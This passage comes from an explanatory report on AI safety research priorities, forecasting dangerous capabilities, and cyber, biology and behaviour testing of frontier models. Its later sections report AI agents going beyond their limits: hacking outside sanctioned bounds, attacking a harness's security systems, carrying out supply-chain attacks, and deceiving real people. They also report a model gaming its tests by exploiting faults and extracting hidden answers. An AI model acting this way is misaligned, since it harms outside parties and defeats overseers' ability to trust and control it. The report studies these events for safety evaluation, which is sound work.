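| 4 | Hardware that protects AI models and data during use | 42.73 | Incident response recommendations | 1.00 |
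| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | Risk management framework for AI agents | 0.84 |
| 6 | Public-private investment in security | 38.50 | Threat models of AI attacking the systems that host it | 0.65 |
| 7 | Organisations for sharing information and incidents | 37.89 | Protocols for reporting incidents | 0.59 |
| 8 | Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | Technical security standards | 0.54 |
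| 9 | Tamper-proof hardware for storing and using models | 35.54 | Linking AI's cyber capabilities to effects on society | 0.53 |
| 10 | Provable prevention of specific dangerous actions | 35.20 | Shared definitions for the field | 0.51 |

These scores come from the paper's appendix. The lists in its main text merge three information-sharing projects and leave the assessment protocols out of the cost-effectiveness list, although their score would put them second.

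The two rankings differ mainly because large institutions are hard to build. Irregular, the AI security company that produced the study with the research organisation RAND, reports in *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) that the most cost-effective work is foundational, such as shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response practices. Many of the most important projects need government action or public-private partnerships, and others need difficult technical research.

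The resource hub finished far ahead of a national deterrence strategy on cost-effectiveness, even though its importance score was only 8.75, less than a fifth of the strategy's. This is because the formula divides by effort and existing work, and the published scores imply that this divisor was roughly 70 times larger for the strategy.

O'Brien and colleagues found a similar divide in 2025. Their respondents rated eight research areas, including applied security work, as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Both exercises suggest that a funder with a small budget should choose different work from a government with a large one.

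The apparent agreement on "assessment" is weaker. Assessment protocols were the only project in the top ten on both of Gekker and colleagues' measures, but this doesn't confirm the high ranking of evaluations in 2025. The protocols test how secure a company and its systems are, for instance whether a thief could copy a model. They don't test what the model could help someone do, so a company with excellent security could still have an extremely dangerous model.

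The exact ranks in this study are also sensitive to individual ratings. Gekker and colleagues converted importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, to match the descriptions given to raters. If one of the 14 raters changed a project's 5 to a 4, its average would fall by at least 90 ÷ 14 ≈ 6.4 points, enough to move the deterrence strategy from first place to fifth or lower.

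Some of the study's authors had a financial interest in its results. Irregular sells red-teaming and auditing, the subjects of two of the three most cost-effective projects. Another author co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for AI agents. The workshop participants supplied the importance scores, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias, but Irregular's researchers helped design the method. The paper discloses all of this.

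### Where the agreement is real

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) drew on the broadest group. It lists technical problems that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries considered important, but does not rank them. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and government institutes. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues circulated a draft and revised it after comments, aiming to record points of broad agreement.

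The first edition, in 2025, had three parts: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment through monitoring and intervention. The 2026 edition added a fourth, on helping society withstand failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. The new part includes tracking AI use across society and responding to incidents.

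The document shows that monitoring belongs on the research agenda, but not that it should come before other items. Monitoring is one of the document's three parts, but this does not mean that contributors wanted a third of the money to go there. The lengths of the 2026 chapters, four pages on control and 14 on building trustworthy systems, are no better as a guide to spending.

Testing for dangerous capabilities has the widest support. Schuett and colleagues' respondents wanted companies to do it, O'Brien and colleagues' respondents rated research on it highly, and the Singapore contributors called for harder cyber tests and better studies of how much AI helps would-be attackers. Schuett and colleagues' respondents also rated incident reporting highly, at 1.7, and it appears in the Singapore agenda and in Gekker and colleagues' lists.

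Experts also agree that AI agents need closer supervision, though they favour different methods. Agent monitoring came fourth in the 2025 survey. Rules for agents came third on importance in Gekker and colleagues' workshop. These rules would limit what an agent can do and help people check what it did. The Singapore contributors asked for real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene while an agent is running.

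Forecasting, which ranked first in 2025, gets much less support from the other exercises. Neither of Gekker and colleagues' top-ten lists includes predicting what future models will be able to do. The Singapore agenda includes forecasting future risks but does not single it out. Schuett and colleagues' respondents did support assessing risks before training a model, with a score of 1.6, which a developer can hardly do without some forecast of the model's abilities. That result supports using forecasts but doesn't show whether research could make them good enough.

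These groups are also not fully independent. At least ten people, including Casper, are named in both the Delphi study and the Singapore document. The Singapore document also draws on other recent attempts to set research priorities. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the same people giving the same opinion twice, or from one document building on another.

Agreement among experts that early warning matters is not always a reason to fund more research on it. Casper and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. Where a good test or monitor already exists, requiring companies to use it may reduce risk more than funding improvements to it.

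## Can dangerous capabilities be forecast before they appear?

Researchers can forecast some abilities quite well, but have been poor at forecasting when those abilities will arrive. They have used the scores of weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do at a particular task, and a few hundred sampled requests to estimate how a model would behave over tens of thousands. The best-known forecasts of timing have been too slow because progress sped up after people measured its pace.

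Forecasting new abilities was the top-ranked area in O'Brien and colleagues' survey. The area also includes research on whether making models larger is enough to produce a given ability.

### Why abilities can seem to arrive suddenly

Developers make models more capable partly by scaling them up, which means training larger networks on more data with more computing power. Average performance then improves along a regular curve. A common measure is how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, and this error follows a scaling law:

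**log(error) ≈ a − b × log(computing power)**

Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about the same proportion, so developers can train a few small models, work out the constants a and b, and estimate the error of a much larger model before paying to train it.

Particular abilities can look much less regular. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a dispute over abilities that other researchers had called "emergent" because they seemed to appear abruptly once models passed a certain size. Some researchers attribute the abruptness to how the tests are scored. Suppose a test gives credit only for completing all ten steps of a task, and success on one step does not affect the next. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

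| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

Success on each step rises by 15 percentage points from row to row, but someone who sees only the right-hand column would see little change at first, then a jump from 11% to 60%.

Small differences in the success rate per step can matter even more in longer tasks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, success rates of 96.3% and 98.4% per step would produce those results.

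Too few measurements can have a similar effect. Ruan and colleagues point out that a smooth but steep curve looks like a jump when researchers have only five models spread over a huge range of computing power.

Under either explanation, harm could still arrive abruptly even if the underlying skill grew steadily, because a novice who relies on the model for all ten steps may gain little from the first nine. But if scoring is the cause, forecasters can get earlier notice by measuring partial progress, such as the number of steps completed. This requires knowing the steps, which is difficult for an attack that nobody has thought of.

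### Predicting a new ability from existing scores

Ruan and colleagues found a way to forecast abilities without training any models. They used models that other people had already released:

1. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills.
2. They reduced each model's scores to three numbers, using a statistical technique that finds the combinations of scores that differ most between models. The three numbers accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first was a weighted average of all the tests, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.
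3. They took the 47 models trained with the least computing power and fitted an S-shaped curve linking the three numbers to success on a new task.
4. They used the curve to predict how the 30 larger models would do at that task, and compared the predictions with the actual results.

The curve has the form

**success rate ≈ σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + c), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)**

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's three numbers. The weights and the constant c come from fitting the curve to the weaker models. The function σ keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. The three numbers predict better than computing power does because some families of models get much more ability than others from the same amount of computing.

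The four main test tasks all came from the list of supposedly emergent abilities: subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Ruan and colleagues predicted the larger models' results accurately, even when the models used to fit the curve did only slightly better than chance. Predictions based on computing power alone were much worse. The same approach predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of clearly weaker models.

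A method can fit old data well and still fail on new models, so Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 before testing them on new models. By September they had 20 to check, including one from Meta far larger than those used to fit the curves. The predictions held up on the four tasks.

This is good evidence that some apparent jumps are predictable, but it dates from 2024 and concerns harmless skills. To apply the method to a dangerous ability, researchers need a test for that ability and some existing models that do slightly better than chance on it. If every current model fails completely at a step in making a weapon, researchers have no trend to extrapolate.

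The method also doesn't predict when a capability will appear. It can estimate how well a model with certain general abilities would do at a new task, but someone still has to predict when a company will build that model.

### Predicting rare behaviour from a small sample

A model that behaves well in a thousand tests may still misbehave when millions of people use it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict such failures before a model's release.

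A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that it usually refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues therefore estimated the probability that each test request would produce one, instead of just recording whether it did so on a single try. They concentrated on the most dangerous requests in the sample, and found that the highest probability tends to grow in a regular way as the number of requests, n, increases:

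**−log(highest probability) ≈ c × n⁻ᵏ**

Here c and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten most dangerous requests.

For example, suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests. The tenth most dangerous gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the most dangerous gets one once in 100 tries. Moving from the top 1% of requests to the top 0.1% has halved the number of zeros in the odds, from four to two. If every further tenfold increase in the number of requests halves it again, the most dangerous of 10,000 requests will get a harmful answer about once in ten tries, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about once in three, even though no request in the test got one more than 1% of the time.

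Risk can also build up across many requests when no single request is especially risky. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the most dangerous request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. The forecasts underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole sample.

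They also gave a model different instructions about its role and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of five percentage points. On questions where no instructions in the test sample made the bad choice more likely than not, the average error was 14 points. A warning would be most useful in those cases, but the forecasts were only slightly better than those of the simpler method, which were off by 18 points.

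A factor of ten is a large error for a developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The method also assumes that later users' requests will resemble those in the test sample, but a determined attacker will adapt. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast as real requests come in, which would make it a form of monitoring. The model must already exist, so the method can provide warning before a wide release but not before training.

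### Predicting when abilities will arrive

METR's *time horizon* is the most widely used measure for forecasting when capabilities will appear. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours. One of the measure's main authors corrects this misreading in a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations (METR (2026)).

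METR gave each model about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fitted a curve to the results:

**chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))**

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes in the revised figures that METR (2026) published in January. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, which is at least four doublings from 60 minutes.

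| Pace | Time for four doublings | Horizon in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 28 months | 3.6 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 16 months | 9.5 hours |
| What happened | About 13 months | At least 16 hours |

A government that had relied on the seven-month trend would have expected 16-hour tasks in June 2027, and would have lost 15 months of preparation. The pace since 2024 was a much better guide. The doubling time for that period was 89 days in METR's January figures, so four doublings would take about a year. But a forecaster in early 2025 had far less of this recent data, and could not know whether the faster pace would last.

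The measurements are also very uncertain. In March 2026, METR corrected a calculation mistake that had made the fitted curves too flat and exaggerated the horizons of strong models. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. The result for Mythos Preview was therefore at the limit of what METR could measure.

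Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, with a confidence interval from five to 66 hours. METR had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and had timed people on only five of them. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to about seven hours. When METR recalculated the horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to nine, because better results on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

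These errors are probably too small to reconcile the measurements with the seven-month trend. The trend implies a horizon of 3.6 hours for Mythos Preview, less than a quarter of the published minimum of 16 hours, but METR describes its usual uncertainty as about a factor of two in either direction. Even if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 106 minutes, the top of its confidence interval, the rise to 16 hours would have taken 3.2 doublings of about four months each.

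It is harder to settle whether the horizon measures anything relevant to danger. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. Software marks the answers, mistakes usually have minor consequences, and no other agents compete or interfere. This is a serious objection to using the graph to forecast the replacement of office workers. The objection is weaker for hacking, where an attacker can often check whether an attack worked and try again, although a mistake in a real network may alert its defenders.

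METR's later work partly supports both sides. In November 2026 it published results on longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models kept improving exponentially on work that software can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that the best models could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months.

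More capable models may also be harder to measure because they cheat. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited faults in the tests and in one case extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. The model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts, so a forecaster could not tell how well the model fitted the trend.

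### Other forecasts that proved too slow

AISI had similar trouble forecasting cyber abilities. It measures how long the cyber tasks are that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. At the first rate, tasks would become 2.8 times as long in a year, and at the second, 5.9 times. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend implied. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

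Even those results understate what the models could do. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because models with no limit succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks lasting eight hours or more. AISI had only a small number of long tasks, and it relied on experts' estimates for most task lengths.

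AISI describes its fitted curve as "not a future prediction". It also says that the results do not show when AI will reach a particular danger level or how well it would attack a defended system. Forecasting danger from a trend in test scores therefore also requires an estimate of how much harm a given score would allow. Anyone using such trends to decide when new rules should take effect would have to allow for errors in both the projected scores and that estimate.

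Individual experts have made similar mistakes. On 14 January, a METR employee made forecasts for 2026, and a month later wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that those for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". In November, METR reported that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). He adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected development to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

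These examples are not representative, since people are more likely to write about forecasts that failed dramatically. But they do suggest why forecasts made outside the companies can lag. METR had access to Anthropic's unreleased models, and Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration is much harder to see in the public ones. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI helping with the research. Someone extrapolating from computing power and public test scores would have missed both the evidence of the acceleration and its cause.

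### Could better forecasts speed up the danger?

One respondent to O'Brien and colleagues' survey worried that forecasting research would help developers build more capable AI, which could cancel out the research's safety benefits. Developers already use scaling laws to choose a model's size and design, and Ruan and colleagues present their method as a tool for improving algorithms. For example, they used small models to predict how much larger ones would gain from reasoning step by step before answering. A developer could use such a forecast to abandon a weak technique early and spend the money on a better one.

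The respondent suggested helping independent researchers and academic laboratories work with the most advanced models. That would give outsiders some of the information that companies already have, but companies could still use whatever the academics published.

A better reply is that large developers have strong commercial reasons to do this research anyway. A published method may therefore add little to what they know, while giving governments and outside researchers a forecast they would otherwise lack. The reply is weaker for smaller developers, who could use Ruan and colleagues' method because it requires no training and can work with results from only 10 to 20 models.

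Forecasts also differ in how much they speed up AI development. Jones and colleagues' method estimates how often a model will fail, which helps a company fix the failures but does little to make the model more capable. But an attacker could use it, as the researchers did, to predict which of two models would be better at writing requests that draw out harmful answers. A funder worried about speeding up AI development could still reasonably prefer this work to research that predicts which training techniques will work.

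## Do capability tests give warning in time?

Once a model exists, evaluators can test it for dangerous abilities instead of forecasting them. In cybersecurity, such tests have given useful warning before release. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that an unreleased model might have reached its highest danger level, and launched the model almost four weeks later with stronger safeguards. Useful warning has been harder to get in biology, because quick tests reveal little about laboratory work and realistic ones take months. Tests of how models tend to behave have given conflicting results, even for the same model.

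### From a test score to a warning

Evaluators start with a specific threat, such as a person with no laboratory training who wants to grow a virus. They work out which steps that person would normally fail at and build tasks to stand in for those steps. For example, METR's template suggests giving non-experts safe tasks that require the same skills as making a weapon, and comparing people who have the model's help with people who don't.

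The best tasks are those that any dangerous model would need to be able to do. A model that fails them very likely lacks the dangerous ability. Passing is weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, because it might still fail at other steps of a real attack.

A model's failure on a capability test is good evidence that it lacks the capability only if the evaluators tried hard to make it succeed, a process called elicitation. Under METR's template, evaluators should make the kind of effort that a criminal with a full copy of the model might make. This could include training it further on harmful tasks, connecting it to tools and having several copies work together.

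The developer then compares the result with a threshold below the dangerous level. In a 2025 framework, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI call the threshold a "yellow line" and the dangerous level a "red line". A model near a yellow line gets extra protection and oversight, and crossing a red line can stop its development or release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes this framework and counts twelve companies that had published safety policies with thresholds by December 2025.

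Finally, a test result has to lead to action. METR's template calls for a halt to development if the developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's abilities. Such commitments can change, and Zhang, Kodama and colleagues note that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development.

### How low the alarm has to be

Developers test at intervals, so the alarm has to go off while models are still harmless if they could become dangerous before the next test. Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours. The developer tests every six months and expects the length of task its models can complete to double every eight months, as AISI estimated for cyber tasks in November 2025. Between tests, that length would grow by a factor of 2^(6/8),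 or about 1.7. An alarm at 12 hours looks low enough, because 12 hours times 1.7 is about 20.

Now suppose the true doubling time is 4.7 months, AISI's revised estimate from February 2026. A model that can handle tasks of just under 12 hours passes the test. It or its successor reaches 20 hours about three and a half months later, and almost 29 by the next test. The developer has then had a dangerous model for two and a half months without knowing it.

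The developer also needs time to respond. The highest safe alarm level is therefore:

**alarm level = danger level ÷ 2^((time between tests + time to respond) ÷ doubling time)**

| Doubling time | Time between tests | Time to respond | Highest safe alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6 months | None | 11.9 hours |
| 4.7 months | 6 months | None | 8.3 hours |
| 4.7 months | 6 months | 3 months | 5.3 hours |
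| 4.7 months | 1 month | 3 months | 11.1 hours |

Testing more often helps as much here as lowering the alarm, but real progress comes in jumps, when a developer finishes a new model. METR's template lists scores on BioLP-Bench, a test of how well models understand laboratory protocols. GPT-4o scored 20%, OpenAI's later model o1 scored 33%, and the average expert scored 38.4%. If a developer treated the expert score as the danger level and expected another jump of 13 points, it would have to set the alarm at about 25%.

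METR's template also guards against jumps in capability. Before training a larger version of a leading model, the developer must argue in writing, using test results and scaling laws, that the next version will not cross a danger threshold for which the developer has no safeguards. An outside body must approve this argument. The warning would then come before the training run, but it would rely on a kind of forecast that has often underestimated the pace of progress.

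The price of a low alarm is more false alarms, each of which restricts or delays a useful product for nothing.

### Cyber ratings came before release

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two upper levels for cyber ability. OpenAI counts a model as "High" if it can develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. "Critical" requires much more independence. The model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

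In November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of OpenAI's High level for cyber capability, but OpenAI expected models to reach that level "in the near future" and began planning as though each new model might. On 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

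Results from Irregular, an outside tester, show how cautious this was. Its *Model Evaluation* found GPT-5.3-Codex strong on well-defined tasks but weak at long-term planning, and the model completed none of the scenarios in a test called CyScenarioBench. Irregular describes High as a conservative stance that can be triggered by "canary thresholds", named after the birds miners used to detect gas.

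According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company responded to the rating by training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and using automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. It expected this to affect a very small share of use. So if the rating was a false alarm, it did fairly little harm, and OpenAI gained experience with the safeguards before it had a more dangerous model.

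That model was GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating, based on tests from the previous few days. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all the model's work as an agent, including during training. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. OpenAI launched the model on 3 September.

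For the public, the warning came before the danger, and OpenAI used the time to strengthen its safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

The tests in early August measured an ability that Astra already had, so OpenAI had been training and using the model internally for some time before it knew to apply the stricter controls. Models with lower ratings can also be unsafe to work with. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

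The Critical rating also involved judgement. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in the model's training data. OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. The definition refers to "many" systems and these published examples cover far fewer, so OpenAI had to infer that Astra could do the same elsewhere. The inference is reasonable, and if it is wrong, it overstates the risk, which is better for a warning than understating it.

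AISI has provided independent evidence of how quickly these abilities grew. It estimates that its simulated 32-step attack on a company network would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, a newer version finished it in six of ten attempts and also became the first to complete AISI's second simulated network, in three of ten attempts, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

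Counting completed steps gave earlier warning than counting finished attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, never finished the 32-step attack but completed 16 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview.

The simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones because no defenders respond and there is no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

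Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the argument that the alarm over these models was overdone, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and its launch caused no catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a warning that leads people to prevent harm will often look exaggerated afterwards. The safeguards may have worked, or defenders may have fixed their systems in time. Capable criminals may also have been slow to adopt the model.

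### Biology tests are either quick or realistic

In an afternoon, evaluators can ask a model questions about biology. Testing it on practical research tasks takes longer, and finding out whether it changes what people can achieve takes longer still. Each step brings the test closer to the real danger, as *BioTIER* (2026) explains, but developers release newer models while the slower tests run.

AI now makes a large difference on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities.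 About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the models' safeguards.

That effect was much larger than earlier studies had found. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 OpenAI study in which GPT-4 gave 100 experts and students "at most mild uplift". A later trial found uplift ratios of 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. The tasks and scoring differed, so these results don't establish a trend, although they are consistent with models becoming more useful.

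The best evidence on physical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

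The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%). This result alone gives no sign that the models were dangerous when novices used them.

It is also very weak evidence that they were safe. Hong and colleagues sized the trial on the expectation that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. Only nine people succeeded in total, so the trial could easily miss a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance would require roughly 300 to 400 people in each group.

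The confidence interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

Other measures suggest a small benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight.

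The participants' experiences may explain why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells. The AI group also struggled with a task in which the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors that novices would have had trouble spotting.

Neither problem would necessarily stop a more capable model or a better-trained user. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with a basic university education in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. It also cites evidence that recent models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

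In other respects, the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and worked on each stage as a separate task, so even a clear positive result would not have meant that novices could build a virus on their own.

The trial's timing matters at least as much as its statistics. It began in June 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, almost eight months later. Developers had released newer models by then, and no company is likely to hold back every model for that long. Such trials are more useful for checking quick computer-based tests. If researchers know how a given score on a quick test has translated into laboratory success, they can use that test on the next model with more confidence. They will have to repeat the trials as models and users improve.

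Companies have acted without waiting for laboratory evidence. Anthropic added stronger protections when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant danger threshold. By February 2026, OpenAI was treating its recent models as High capability in biology. The later null result means that these warnings rest mainly on quick tests and expert judgement, and nobody yet knows how far below the level of real danger they came. It doesn't show that the precautions were unnecessary, given how much the trial could have missed.

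### Tests of behaviour disagree

A capable model is more dangerous if it tends to exceed its instructions. AISI unexpectedly got evidence of this tendency from a capability test in July 2026. Seven models attempted a cyber challenge 122 times in total, with internet access and with the developers' cyber filters switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

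| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The model with the most incidents went out of bounds in about one run in five, but that figure does not predict how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents used what it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. A mistake in the instructions also led some agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within its limits, but others went out of bounds even though they had everything they needed.

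The 44 clean runs are only mildly reassuring about the other five models. Even if all five did this at the same rate of one run in 20, there would still be about a 10% chance of seeing no cases in 44 runs.

The most worrying finding was that an agent tried to deceive real people without being told to. AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of pursuing a difficult goal, but is unsure how far the agent understood that its actions were real. AISI had not told the agent to avoid such behaviour, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. The warning came late, since Anthropic had already released Mythos 5, though not in the configuration that AISI tested.

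OpenAI has built tests for this kind of behaviour. One, based on the Hugging Face break-in, gives a model extremely hard cyber tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In another, an automated reviewer refused to let the model take an action, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date".

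Four weeks later, AISI reported almost the opposite. In its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Both results could be correct. OpenAI's claims are mainly about explicit restrictions, and a model can obey every stated rule and still do harmful things that no rule mentions. Astra is also better at hacking, so it may complete attacks that earlier models would try but fail to carry out. Some of the difference would then reflect greater ability rather than a stronger tendency to misbehave, though this matters little to a potential victim.

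A good score on a test modelled on a known incident is also limited evidence about other situations. OpenAI had responded to the Hugging Face break-in by training Astra to respect security restrictions more reliably, and the test measured much the same behaviour. After launch, OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Propensity tests are therefore more useful for warning of problems than for ruling them out, and outsiders should design some of them.

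### Reasons to doubt a reassuring result

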